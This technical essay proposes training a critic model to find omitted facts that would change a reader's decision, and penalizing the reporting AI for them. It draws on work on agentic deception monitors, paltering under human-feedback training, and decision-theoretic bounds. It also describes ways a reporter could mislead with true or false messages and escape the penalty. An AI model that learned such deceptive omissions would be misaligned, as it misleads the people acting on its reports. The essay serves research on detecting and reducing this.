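# Critic models that search for omitted facts that would change a reader's decision

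## What the critic is asked to do, and why

An omission penalty is a proposed training signal for AI systems that report to people. A system that has read ten thousand lines of logs or several hundred documents cannot pass all of it on, so it writes a few sentences and leaves out the rest, which is normally what the person wants. But sometimes the missing part would have changed the person's mind, and the report is misleading even though it contains nothing false. The penalty would penalize the system for such omissions during training.

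The *reporter* is a model that writes a message based on the *full state*, which is everything it has access to when it writes: logs, documents, observations or its own internal representations. The *reader* is the person who acts on the message, although in training a model usually simulates this person. The *critic* is another model that sees both the full state and the message. It must name a decision somebody might face and a true fact, absent from the message, that would change that decision. A *judge*, human or machine, rules on whether the critic's fact is true, omitted and relevant. If it is, the reporter loses reward.

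Nobody appears to have published this whole loop, and the version here combines published parts. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match, a training game in which an agent carries out a task and a monitor that sees every step writes a critique. A fixed verifier checks the critique and, if it is confirmed, turns it into a loss for the agent. The monitor looks for deceptive behaviour but doesn't have to name a decision that the behaviour would affect, which is the requirement the omission penalty adds.

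### True messages that mislead

Consumer law already contains a version of the test. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Directive 2005/29/EC, headed *Misleading omissions*, a commercial practice is misleading if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs and so causes, or is likely to cause, "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The article also allows for the limits of the medium, such as the space on a poster. But the law settles in advance who the reader is (the average consumer) and what kind of decision is at stake (a transaction), while a model that summarises documents for strangers is told neither.

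Language models also have this problem. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the word *paltering* for literally true statements intended to mislead, such as when an assistant praises a fund's strong historical returns but omits its high risks. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Paltering requires intent, but an omission penalty applies equally whether a reporter left out the risks through carelessness or has learned to hide them.

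Whether a given omission does harm depends on who is reading. Take a navigation system that sends the message "Route A is open and 10 minutes shorter". Both halves are true. The map data also contain a 3-tonne weight limit on a bridge along Route A, which the message omits, and the reader thinks such a limit 10% likely. A truck driver would lose 60 minutes at the bridge. Compared with the detour, Route A is therefore worth to him, on average,

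0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = +3 minutes,

and he takes it. Had the message mentioned the limit, he would have taken the detour. A cyclist who gets the same message saves 10 minutes whatever the bridge can carry, and would ride the same way with or without the extra fact.

The truck driver faces a *decision problem*: a set of available actions, with a utility for each action in each possible state of the world. His change from Route A to the detour is a *decision flip*, a change in the reader's best action when one omitted fact is added to the message. The *regret* is the utility he loses by taking the action the message supports instead of the best action under a stated benchmark of better information. His regret here is 60 minutes. The penalty uses regret because counting flips alone would treat a 60-minute loss the same as a ten-second loss.

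Whether the omitted fact would change the driver's decision depends on both his truck and his prior belief. If he thinks the limit has probability *p*, he expects Route A to save him 10 − 70*p* minutes, which is negative once *p* exceeds one in seven. A driver with an equally heavy truck who thinks the limit is 20% likely expects to lose 4 minutes on Route A, so he takes the detour without being told about the limit. To establish that a message misleads, the critic therefore needs the reader's decision and an account of what he already believes, in addition to the message and the map data.

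### One training round

A round starts when the reporter takes a full state *s* and writes a message *m*. It earns the usual reward for its task, such as a reward for a useful answer. The message's length must be limited or penalized. Otherwise, the reporter can avoid every penalty for omissions by copying out the full state, which leaves the reader with ten thousand lines of logs to read.

The critic then receives *s* and *m* and outputs a list of actions, a utility for each action in each state, and a fact *f*. In the bridge case, the actions are "take Route A" and "take the detour", the utilities are the minutes above, and *f* is the weight limit. Somebody must decide beforehand which decision problems the critic may use; this set is its *task class*. Similar adversaries appear in debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge, and in market making, where one model predicts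 a person's eventual verdict while another looks for information that would change it.

The judge then has to establish that *f* is true in *s* and that *m* does not already imply it. When the full state consists of text, a program can do much of the first check. The monitor of Li and colleagues must output the suspect behaviour, the evidence for it, and an explanation of the link between them. Simple string matching rejects any behaviour or evidence that does not occur in the record, and a language model then assesses whether the evidence supports the accusation. This format is sensible for a critic too, because a critic that has to cite a line in the log cannot invent the weight limit.

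The second check is harder, because messages convey more than their words. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, a system that does something similar for political claims. In the paper's example, a politician credits his policies with the lowest unemployment in fifty years. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged workers no longer counted as unemployed. TRACER first sorts the evidence into sentences that the claim states or implies and sentences that it leaves out. Its classifier was 94% accurate at this, measured against labels produced by a language model. Those labels agreed with human judgment on 88% of the 50 samples the team checked by hand.

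TRACER then assesses relevance. It generates the claim's implied message (here, that the economic policies are working), derives assumptions on which that message depends, and negates each one to test whether the message still holds. If it doesn't, hidden evidence that bears on that assumption counts as critical. The critic's task is similar, except that it concerns the reader's action rather than a conclusion. The difference matters because facts about part-time work may undermine the politician's conclusion for everyone who hears it without changing what most of them would do.

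If the judge accepts the fact *f*, the reader model chooses an action twice, first with *m* and then with *m* plus *f*. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-pass comparison for news previews. A model writes its interpretation of an event from only the headline and image, then from the full article. A further step labels the preview misleading if the two interpretations differ substantially on the nature or implications of the event. This method, too, involves no actions or utilities. Its second pass also restores the entire article, whereas the omission penalty restores a single fact so that it is clear which omission the reporter is penalized for.

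The reader model needs a rule for how the reader interprets an omission. The arithmetic above kept the driver's belief at 10% after a message that did not mention the bridge. A driver who knows that this service always lists weight limits would lower his estimate, so the omission would mislead him even more. A suspicious driver might raise it past one in seven and stay off Route A. *Deception Through Half-Truths* (2020) examines the trusting case, specifically how far an adversary can shift a decision by hiding information from someone who does not know that the adversary exists.

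Last, the training program computes the penalty, subtracts it from the reporter's reward and rewards the critic. If the critic loses nothing for a bad accusation, it will make one every round, and the judge will sometimes accept it. Li and colleagues' scoring rule rewards the monitor for correctly exposing a deception, gives it zero for correctly reporting that there is none, and penalizes it for fabricating a charge or missing a real deception. An omission critic also needs the option of reporting that it found nothing, since many short messages are perfectly good.

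### The penalty as a formula

Write *a*(*m*) for the action that the reader model chooses with the message alone, and *a*(*m*, *f*) for its choice once it also has the fact. Let EU stand for expected utility under the reader's beliefs, let *J* be 1 if the judge accepts the critic's claim and 0 if not, and let λ be a number that sets how heavily omissions weigh against everything else. Then

penalty = λ · *J* · [ EU(*a*(*m*, *f*) given *m* and *f*) − EU(*a*(*m*) given *m* and *f*) ]

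and the reporter trains on its ordinary reward minus this penalty. For the truck driver the first term is 0, the value of the detour, and the second is −60, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 60. For the cyclist both terms are 10 and the penalty is zero.

The bracket can never be negative, because *a*(*m*, *f*) is by definition the best choice for someone who believes *m* and *f*. This is convenient, and it hides a trap. Suppose that the council has suspended the weight limit for the week and that the full state records the suspension. It is still true that the bridge has a 3-tonne limit on the books, the message still omits it, and a driver who learned of it would still take the detour. He would arrive 10 minutes later than on Route A. The critic has misled him with a half-truth of its own, and the formula charges the reporter 60 minutes for a harmless omission. The repair is to use the actual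 state as the benchmark:

λ · *J* · [ *u*(*a*(*m*, *f*), *s*) − *u*(*a*(*m*), *s*) ],

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*. With the limit in force this again gives 60. With the limit suspended it gives −10, and a sensible rule would set that to zero.

The omission loses the driver 60 minutes only if the limit exists. He gives that a 10% chance, so his expected loss is 6 minutes. Learning the truth about the bridge before setting out would raise his expected gain by the same 6 minutes, from 3 to 9.

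*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) also measures deception by a listener's regret, but it uses another benchmark, which is what the listener would have earned by acting on prior beliefs, as if the speaker had never spoken. (The printed equation has the opposite sign from the explanation beside it, but the meaning is clear.) The paper rejects the falsehood of individual statements as a criterion, partly because a true statement can leave a false impression and partly because some omissions are unavoidable. If the truck driver had already meant to take Route A, the message would leave him no worse off than silence, so his regret on this benchmark would be zero, even though the weight limit was in the map data. An omission penalty has to catch that case, so it compares the reader's choice with the one he would make if told the omitted fact.

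None of the quantities in the formula comes for free. The table lists what somebody has to supply before the first round.

| Part | What has to be settled | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Task class | Which actions and utilities the critic may propose | Road users choosing between Route A and a detour |
| Utility scale | A common unit, so that the critic cannot enlarge the stakes at will | Minutes |
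| Prior beliefs | What the reader expects about matters outside the message | A 10% chance of a weight limit |
| Rule for silence | What the reader infers when the message omits something | Nothing; the 10% stands |
| Size of a fact | How much the critic may pack into *f* | One restriction on one bridge |
| Judge | How to test that *f* is true and that *m* does not imply it | A comparison with the map data |
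| Benchmark | The better information against which regret counts | The actual state of the bridge |
| Weight λ | The exchange rate between omissions and ordinary reward | 1 |

Most of these are engineering choices that a developer could make fairly well for a narrow product. The task class is different because it represents the reader's goals, and a reporter that serves the general public has no list of those goals.

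### Matching beliefs instead of decisions

One way around the difficulty is to leave out decisions and require only that the message give the reader the right beliefs. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) develops this approach for a setting where the reporter's knowledge is not in words. It studies pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by exchanging vectors of numbers, such as two cars that cannot see each other and must cross an intersection without colliding. Humans cannot interpret these vectors, called neuralese, and there are no bilingual speakers to provide the data that an ordinary translation system needs.

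Their solution was to define meaning by effect on belief. A message *z* induces in a listener a probability distribution β(*z*) over the situations the speaker might be in. The best translation of a machine message *z* is the human phrase *z*′ with the smallest average value of

D(β(*z*) ‖ β(*z*′)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each situation, and average these logarithms using the first distribution as weights. The divergence is zero when the two messages leave the listener with identical beliefs, and grows as the beliefs come apart. The average runs over the contexts in which the messages occur. What the listener wants appears nowhere in the definition, so nobody has to supply a goal.

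Belief matching worked reasonably well. In games where a listener had to pick out the right colour or bird, it beat a conventional criterion that chose the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations. In the driving game, it earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the conventional criterion and 1.93 for two machine agents with a common language. For part of the evaluation, Andreas and colleagues replaced human listeners with an early reader model, a simple model fitted to human data. It matched people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

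Because belief matching leaves out the goal, it weights each difference in belief by its improbability. Suppose the full state includes two independent facts about the bridge: it has a weight limit, which the reader thought 10% likely, and its railings are green, which the reader thought 1% likely. Omitting a true fact that the reader gave probability *p* adds ln(1/*p*) to the KL divergence, which is 2.30 for the weight limit and 4.61 for the railing color. If the message has room for only one of them, belief matching selects the railing color.

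Andreas and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on the translation loses at most √(2D) in reward compared with one who understands the original. This bound holds for any such reward function, so when D is small it is useful even if the reader's goal is unknown. But for the missing weight limit, the bound is √(2 × 2.30), or about 2.1, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards and so guarantees the truck driver nothing. The bound is informative only when D is below one half, which for a single omitted fact means that the reader already thought it at least 61% likely.

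A more recent measure has the same property. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the world as a list of yes-or-no features and adds up the gaps between the truth and the listener's belief on each, before and after a conversation. It then uses the resulting score, *belief misalignment*, as a penalty in training. Every feature carries the same weight, so if both bridge facts were on the list, disclosing the weight limit would improve the score by 0.9 and disclosing the paint by 0.99. In practice the designer would leave the paint off, which gives a rough statement of the reader's goals by assigning a weight of one to everything on the list and zero to the rest.

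One reason to measure a listener's beliefs is that people seem to judge deception largely by them. In the 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 50 participants rated how deceptive a speaker had been in several kinds of conversation. For a house sale, the ratings correlated at 0.67 with regret about the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, at only 0.34 with regret about the listener's task reward, and at 0.70 with a combination of the two. The other two scenarios showed the same order with weaker correlations. A developer who wanted to penalise whatever people call deceptive would therefore do better to start from beliefs. The omission penalty is narrower and targets only facts whose absence leaves someone worse off.

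Scoring by decisions can also fail, and Andreas and colleagues chose belief matching with this in mind. In their illustration, one language has a separate name for each of three shapes, and another has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" depending on the shape's size. For a hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only "few" makes him pull the correct lever. A translator that optimizes only for the correct action will therefore pick the misleading word.

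An omission penalty can also reward a reporter for making false statements. Suppose Route A is open but has a weight limit that a truck exceeds. If the reporter writes "Route A is closed", the truck driver takes the detour, and telling him about the weight limit wouldn't change his decision. The critic can still win by pointing out that a cyclist would use the road if told it was open, but only if the task class includes cyclists. If it includes only truck drivers, the false message escapes the omission penalty, so the reporter needs a separate penalty for false statements.

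## Mathematical results: is the penalty well defined?

The penalty formula takes the decision problem as given, but the critic chooses it, and the critic earns more when the regret is larger. Its choice therefore amounts to a maximum. Write *T* for the task class. Given a full state *s* and a message *m*, a perfect critic finds

max [ *u*(*a*(*m*, *f*), *s*) − *u*(*a*(*m*), *s*) ],

where the maximum runs over every decision problem in *T* and every true fact *f* that *m* omits. The penalty is λ times this number. To be well defined it needs a finite maximum, and to be of any use in training that maximum must be larger for bad messages than for good ones. Both depend on *T*.

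### When the critic may propose any decision

Suppose that *T* contains every possible decision problem, and that learning *f* would raise the reader's probability for some event *E* from *p* to *q*. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if *E* occurs and costs *c*, where *c* is between *p* and *q*. With the message alone, the reader expects to gain *p* − *c*, which is negative, so he declines. Once he knows *f*, he expects to gain *q* − *c*, which is positive, so he buys. If *f* lowers the probability, the same argument works with the reader selling the ticket. Every omitted fact that changes a belief, however slightly, therefore flips some decision in *T*.

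The simplest event to bet on is the fact itself. The reader of the bridge message thought green railings were 1% likely, so he would turn down a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if they are green. The railings are green, so the message's omission made him miss a 50-cent profit. When bets like this are available, every true fact that the reader did not already know passes the judge's relevance test, and the omission penalty becomes a penalty for incompleteness.

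Scoring against the actual state, which fixed the problem with the suspended weight limit, doesn't help here. A free critic can still propose a bet on whether the council's register lists a limit. The register does list one, so a reader who knew that would have won the bet.

The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. If the ticket pays 1,000 dollars and costs 500, the regret is a thousand times as large even though the flip is the same. Without a fixed utility scale, the penalty has no maximum.

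The bridge example shows the same problem without any betting. Keep the 10 minutes that Route A saves and the driver's 10% belief in a weight limit, but let the critic choose the loss *L* that he suffers if the limit exists. He expects Route A to gain him

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *L* = 9 − 0.1*L* minutes,

so he takes it for any *L* below 90, and for each of those values the news of the limit sends him to the detour. Above 90 he takes the detour anyway. A critic that earns the regret will therefore describe a driver who loses 90 minutes, or a shade less if ties go to the detour, although the real truck driver loses 60. If the critic may also choose the time saved, the flip occurs for any loss up to nine times that saving, and again there is no maximum.

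### Utilities between 0 and 1

The obvious repair is to require every utility to lie between 0 and 1. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), which studies the losses that unreliable forecasts cause for their users, imposes the same limit. The paper describes this as mere normalisation, since multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the loss by that constant. That is fair when the aim is to bring everyone's loss to zero, but when a short message can't fit every fact, the scale also determines whose loss counts as large.

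The worst case is easy to work out for a yes/no fact. Let the reader give its true value probability *p*. Let *a* be the action he takes with the message alone, *b* the action he would take if he knew the truth, and *x* his regret. Since he chose *a*, he must have expected it to do at least as well as *b*. He gave probability *p* to losing *x* by that choice, and probability 1 − *p* to the fact having its other value, in which case *a* can beat *b* by at most 1. Hence

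*p* · *x* ≤ (1 − *p*) · 1.

Regret cannot exceed 1 either, so the worst realised regret is

min(1, (1 − *p*)/*p*).

The following decision problem attains it. Let *a* yield 0 if the fact has its true value and 1 otherwise, and let *b* yield *x* if the fact has its true value and 0 otherwise. When *p* is below one half, this is a guessing game with one point for the right answer, and the reader guesses wrong.

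| Probability the reader gave to the truth | Worst realised regret | Distance between beliefs, 1 − *p* | Twice that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (green railings) | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 (weight limit) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

So any fact that the reader thought less likely than not incurs the full penalty of 1, whether it concerns the weight limit or the paint. Ten thousand lines of logs will nearly always contain such a fact that doesn't fit in the message, and then the critic scores 1 whatever the reporter writes. Subtracting the same amount from every message's score does not change which message scores highest, so the reporter learns nothing from the penalty.

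Many facts shift a belief without settling it, and a more general bound covers these. Let *P* be the reader's beliefs with the message alone and *Q* his beliefs once he also knows *f*. *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models* (Mariucci, 2016) defines the *total variation distance* between them, *t*, as the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any single event. If a utility stays between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most *t* when *Q* replaces *P*.

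Now let *a* be the best action under *P* and *b* the best under *Q*, and write the regret, judged by *Q*, as a sum of three differences:

[E_*Q* *u*(*b*) − E_*P* *u*(*b*)] + [E_*P* *u*(*b*) − E_*P* *u*(*a*)] + [E_*P* *u*(*a*) − E_*Q* *u*(*a*)].

Each outer bracket is at most *t*. The middle one is at most zero because *a* is the best action under *P*, so the expected regret is at most 2*t*.

The critic can also always find a decision with an expected regret of at least *t*. It chooses the event whose probability rises most when the reader learns *f*, and offers a ticket on that event at the price the uninformed reader thinks fair. The reader has no reason to buy, but under *Q* the ticket is worth *t* more than it costs. The worst expected regret over all decisions therefore lies between *t* and 2*t*. The √(2D) bound of Andreas and colleagues follows from the upper bound of 2*t*, because the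 total variation *t* is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence.

Fixing the scale makes the penalty finite, but it also keeps the penalty within a factor of two of *t*, which does not depend on what the reader is trying to do. If a developer allows every decision problem, the penalty is therefore an indirect form of belief matching that also requires a critic.

### Blackwell's order and Le Cam's deficiency

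Statisticians have studied the worst case over all decisions since the 1950s. They compare *information sources*, meaning anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) states David Blackwell's theorem that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means someone could produce the second signal by processing the first, perhaps with added noise, without looking at the world again.

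A reporter's message is a garbling of the full state, so nobody does better with the message than with the full state. The message serves everyone as well as the full state only if they can reconstruct from it everything that the full state reveals about the world. Most pairs of short messages are not comparable in Blackwell's order. For example, a message about the weight limit is better for truck drivers and a message about the railings is better for a painting contractor, but neither is a garbling of the other.

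Lucien Le Cam replaced this partial order with a number, the *deficiency*. Here, it measures how well someone who has only the message can imitate the full state. They may process the message by any fixed procedure, including a random one. A procedure's error is the largest total variation distance, across all states of the world, between the imitation and the full state. The deficiency is the smallest error that any procedure can achieve.

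Mariucci gives the theorem that connects deficiency to decisions. If the deficiency is below ε, then for any losses between 0 and 1, a user of the message can match any decision rule based on the full state to within ε in every state of the world. The converse also holds. Wang derives the same result for payoffs, showing that the deficiency equals the most that one source can fall short of another across all decision problems with utilities between 0 and 1.

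The deficiency is large when messages are short. Suppose that the weight limit on the bridge may be any whole number of tonnes from 1 to 100, and that the reporter can send one of ten messages. The reporter could use them to name the range (1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on). A reader who must name the exact limit will then be right one time in ten, so the deficiency is 0.9. No other code does better, because the reader's chances of being right, added up over all 100 limits, cannot exceed the number of messages. In general, the deficiency is 1 − *K*/*n* for *K* messages and *n* possible limits. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 90 messages, almost as many as there are limits, so there would be little compression.

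A length limit thus turns the penalty into a minimax problem, in which the reporter picks a code to minimize the largest regret and the critic picks the decision where regret is largest. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a general form of this problem. A system sees some evidence and stores a summary before learning which task the summary is for. The problem is to find the least information about the evidence that the summary must keep so that, for every task in a given class, its user loses on average at most *D* compared with someone who has all the evidence.

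If every finite set of options is allowed, a finite summary may not help at all. Soltanalian proves that when the evidence reveals a continuous quantity exactly, every finite summary leaves a worst-case regret of 1. When the evidence takes separate, countable values, as text does, the guarantee is only that a long enough summary can bring the regret as close to zero as one likes.

Limiting the number of options in a decision can greatly reduce the worst-case regret. In one of the paper's examples, the world consists of infinitely many coin flips and the evidence reveals flip number *j* with probability 1/*j*. For decisions with at most two options, or at most a thousand, some finite summary brings the worst-case regret as close to zero as desired. But any single finite summary that has to serve decisions with any number of options leaves a worst-case regret of 1.

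Deficiency is also hard to compute, and Mariucci notes that explicit calculations are rare. This is one reason to use a learned critic, which searches for the maximum regret instead of calculating it. The regret on any decision the critic finds is a lower bound on that maximum, but a failure to find one proves nothing about the message.

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, trained neural networks on a variant of deficiency that replaces the worst case over all decisions with a single task. In this task, the user of a summary assigns a probability to each outcome and loses more the lower the probability he gave to the one that occurred. With their logarithmic score, the regret on this task equals an average KL divergence, which makes training practical but is again a form of belief matching.

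### What a narrower task class buys

At the opposite extreme, *T* contains one known decision. For this case, Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, sets out the familiar result that two full states may share a message exactly when they call for the same action. A reporter that serves one 18-tonne truck needs two messages, "take Route A" and "take the detour", whatever the exact limit, while a reporter that serves a cyclist needs none. If a small loss is acceptable, Walsh lets the code merge more states as long as the average regret stays below a chosen level.

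Walsh also gives an example in which a confidence figure hides an omission that matters for one decision. A system is 90% confident in each of two findings, but one comes from a clean source and the other from a fragile one. Acting on the finding is worth 0.50 if the source is clean and −0.10 if it is fragile, while checking first is worth 0.35 either way. If the reader hears only "90% confident" and thinks both kinds of source equally likely, acting is worth 0.20 on average, so he checks. When the source is clean, he loses 0.15 because he wasn't told that it was.

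The interesting task classes contain more than one decision but not every possible decision. In the example with 100 possible weight limits, suppose that the limits are equally likely and that *T* contains every choice between crossing and taking the detour, for a vehicle of any weight and with any utilities between 0 and 1. The same ten messages then leave a driver in doubt only when the limit falls in the same range as his truck's weight, which happens one time in ten. In that case, knowing the limit is worth at most one half on average, because the better of two guesses about a yes/no question is right at least half of the time. His expected regret is therefore at most 0.05, compared with 0.9 when the critic could ask for the exact number.

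Soltanalian describes what a summary has to preserve for such a class. The paper's *joint decision-regret state* is a table that lists, for every action in every permitted task, how much the action's expected loss exceeds that of the best action. When the limit is in force, the truck driver's entries are 60 for Route A and 0 for the detour. When it isn't, they are 0 and 10. The cyclist's are 0 and 10 in both cases. Repainting the railings changes no entry. Soltanalian proves, for a broad range of task classes, that any summary of the evidence can be replaced by a summary of this table that causes the same regret on every task and holds no more information. A reporter trained on the right class would therefore gain nothing by mentioning the paint, and nobody would have to list paint as unimportant.

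Filling in the whole table is impractical if the class is large. The paper also offers an "active-task certificate", a computable bound for design problems of a particular convex form, which accounts for the effort of searching for the tasks that matter. This is the closest mathematical analogue of the critic's search, but it assumes that somebody has already declared the class.

The number of tasks in a class is a poor guide to how long the messages must be, because a large class needs only short messages when its decisions depend on the same few features of the world. In an example adapted from Soltanalian, a county has 512 bridges. A coin flip decides whether they are all open or all closed, and then one bridge, picked at random, gets the opposite status. A driver may ask about any bridge. Sending only the result of the coin flip answers each question correctly 99.8% of the time. If drivers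 tolerate a 10% error rate, just over half a bit per report is enough when many reports are encoded together. Ten unrelated facts, each equally likely to be true or false, have just as many possible states, but a class of only ten questions, one about each fact, requires 5.3 bits at the same error rate.

### Who moves first

These guarantees rest on the assumption in Soltanalian's model that the task does not depend on the actual state or the message. The omission penalty breaks this assumption because the critic reads both before it names a decision. In the county with 512 bridges, the critic will describe a driver headed for the one exceptional bridge, so the message that is right for 99.8% of questions will be wrong for that driver every time.

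The same thing happens with the 100 weight limits. Suppose the true limit is 34 tonnes, the message is "31 to 40", and the critic describes a 35-tonne truck whose driver gets 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The driver thinks he is 60% likely to be allowed across, so he goes ahead and loses the full 1. The critic can find such a truck for nearly every limit. This code therefore gets a penalty close to 1 in most rounds, although any given driver loses at most 0.05 on average, and the penalty is again flat during training.

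One remedy is to make the critic commit to a decision problem before it sees the state, then let it search the record for the omitted fact. Over many rounds, such a critic would do best by spreading its choices across different decision problems. Soltanalian shows that, under mild conditions, the hardest opponent for a summary is a fixed mixture of tasks.

Another remedy is to weight each reader's regret by how common that kind of reader is, but the developer needs data on readers to do this. The problem disappears if the class of readers is small enough for the message to tell each of them everything they need to decide. For three vehicles weighing 3, 18 and 40 tonnes, four possible messages are enough to settle every choice in every state, so the critic finds nothing, no matter how late it moves.

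If the list of options is short, a developer doesn't even need a search. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's only input is a few features of the model's internal activity. For each combination of features, they find the option with the lowest average loss, which gives the best result that any controller with that input could achieve. The gap between this result and the best result with full information is the loss due to missing information. They separate this from the losses due to restrictions on the controller's rules and to imperfect training. An omission penalty needs the same separation, or it will penalize the reporter for facts that the report included but the reader model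 failed to use.

In one of Li and Shen's tests, which used the small model SmolLM2 and human ratings of the responses, two on/off features left an information gap of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller had also received the text of the policy it was supposed to follow, so better training could not have closed the gap.

They also give an example that affects how a judge should test relevance. Three states look alike to the controller. In the first, helping and asking are both acceptable; in the second, asking and refusing; in the third, refusing and helping. Any two states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. A judge that compares the true state with one alternative at a time, to check whether they require different actions, would accept a message that leaves all three states possible.

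### Forecasts for unknown decision makers

Research on forecasting instead narrows the class by limiting what the decisions can be about, usually to one yes/no outcome such as rain, while allowing every bounded utility. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days for which he forecasts a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability.

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) measure a series of forecasts by the largest regret it causes any user with bounded utilities. A user's regret is how much worse they do by following the forecasts than they would have done knowing only the long-run frequency of rain. Their forecasting algorithm keeps the largest total regret to the order of √*T* over *T* days, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero for every such user at once.

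The maximum runs over infinitely many utilities, but it can be computed efficiently. For yes/no outcomes, the worst "V-shaped" scoring rule, which corresponds to a choice between two options, comes within a factor of two of this maximum, so a critic could consider only two-option decisions and lose little. With four or more possible outcomes, no family of scoring rules with finitely many parameters generates all the others in this way.

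Hu and Wu use a stricter standard called Calibration Decision Loss. It is the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Suppose that it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The forecasts are off by 0.2 on average, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. Hu and Wu show that the loss for the decision maker who loses most is at least the square of the average error and at most twice the average error, so here it lies between 0.04 and 0.4. The factor of two matches the bound derived above.

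However, neither measure detects omissions. Suppose one bridge in ten has a weight limit, and a reporter that knows which ones do tells every driver there is a 10% chance of a limit. The report is calibrated for every decision maker, but a truck driver can still get stuck. An omission penalty has to compare the reader with someone who knows the full state, as Soltanalian's regret does.

This research does identify a class of tasks for which the developer doesn't need to know people's utilities. If the developer can name the outcome people care about, such as whether an 18-tonne truck may cross, then the probability of that outcome given the full state is the best possible message for every decision that depends only on that outcome, so cautious and reckless drivers can use the same number.

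The worst case is also hard to measure on real data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts vary continuously between one third and two thirds. In any finite sample every forecast is different, so with hindsight one can assign the right answer to each. Calibration Decision Loss measured this way is at least 1/9 however large the sample, although its true value is zero. The paper's solution is for users to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share each rounded value.

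An omission critic would make the same mistake if it scored messages by later outcomes. It could penalize the reporter for not mentioning rain that no one could have foreseen. The benchmark should therefore be the best action given the full state at the time of writing.

### An adversary that picks the reader's utility

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a game that includes the critic's central move. A sender decides in advance what she will reveal in each state of the world. An adversary who knows her plan picks the receiver's utility, and the receiver then accepts or rejects an offer. The sender's regret is the probability of acceptance she could have achieved had she known that utility, minus the probability she gets.

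If the sender knows nothing about the receiver, her regret with *n* possible states is at least 1 − 2/√*n*, which is 0.8 for 100 states and 0.98 for 10,000. The proof uses a case with roughly √*n* special states, of which one is excellent for the receiver and the rest are disastrous. In all the other states, the offer is slightly bad for him. A sender who knew which state was excellent could group it with the slightly bad ones, and the receiver would nearly always accept. Without that knowledge, she can't tell the excellent state from the disastrous ones, and he will usually reject the offer however she groups the states.

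If the sender knows only how the receiver ranks the states, for example that he prefers higher quality to lower, her regret falls to at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37, however many states there are. She achieves this by drawing a quality threshold at random and revealing whether the product exceeds it, without knowing how much he values quality or what would make him accept. But when a product has two qualities and the receiver prefers more of each, her regret can approach 1 again, unless the two are statistically independent.

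This sender wants the receiver to accept, and the regret measured is her own. A sender who wanted the receiver to choose well, and had no length limit, would reveal the state and have no regret. The figure of 1/*e* therefore does not apply to an omission penalty, which is difficult because of the length limit. But in both settings, a little knowledge about preferences can remove most of the worst-case regret. In the bridge example, knowing only that a higher weight limit is never worse for any driver cut the worst expected regret from 0.9 to 0.05.

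### Does the task class bring the goals back in?

The collapse result shows that if the class of decisions is unrestricted, the penalty measures only lost information. Whatever makes it an omission penalty must therefore come from the developer's choice of which decisions count. A sceptic can object that making this choice amounts to specifying the reader's goals, which the critic had seemed to make unnecessary. On the main point, the sceptic is right.

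But a class can require much less knowledge than a goal does. The comparison below uses the bridge with 100 possible limits and ten messages.

| Task class | What the developer must know | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision, utilities from 0 to 1 | Nothing | 0.9 |
| Cross or detour, any vehicle | Readers care whether their vehicle may cross | at most 0.05 |
| Cross or detour, vehicles of 3, 18 and 40 tonnes | The three weights | 0 (four messages suffice) |
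| Cross or detour, one 18-tonne truck | The exact weight | 0 (two messages suffice) |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between the first row and the second, and anyone who builds a navigation system already has the knowledge that step requires. The reply therefore holds for a product with a recognisable purpose, but it is much weaker for a general assistant that summarises documents for strangers, because no comparable sentence describes what all of its readers care about.

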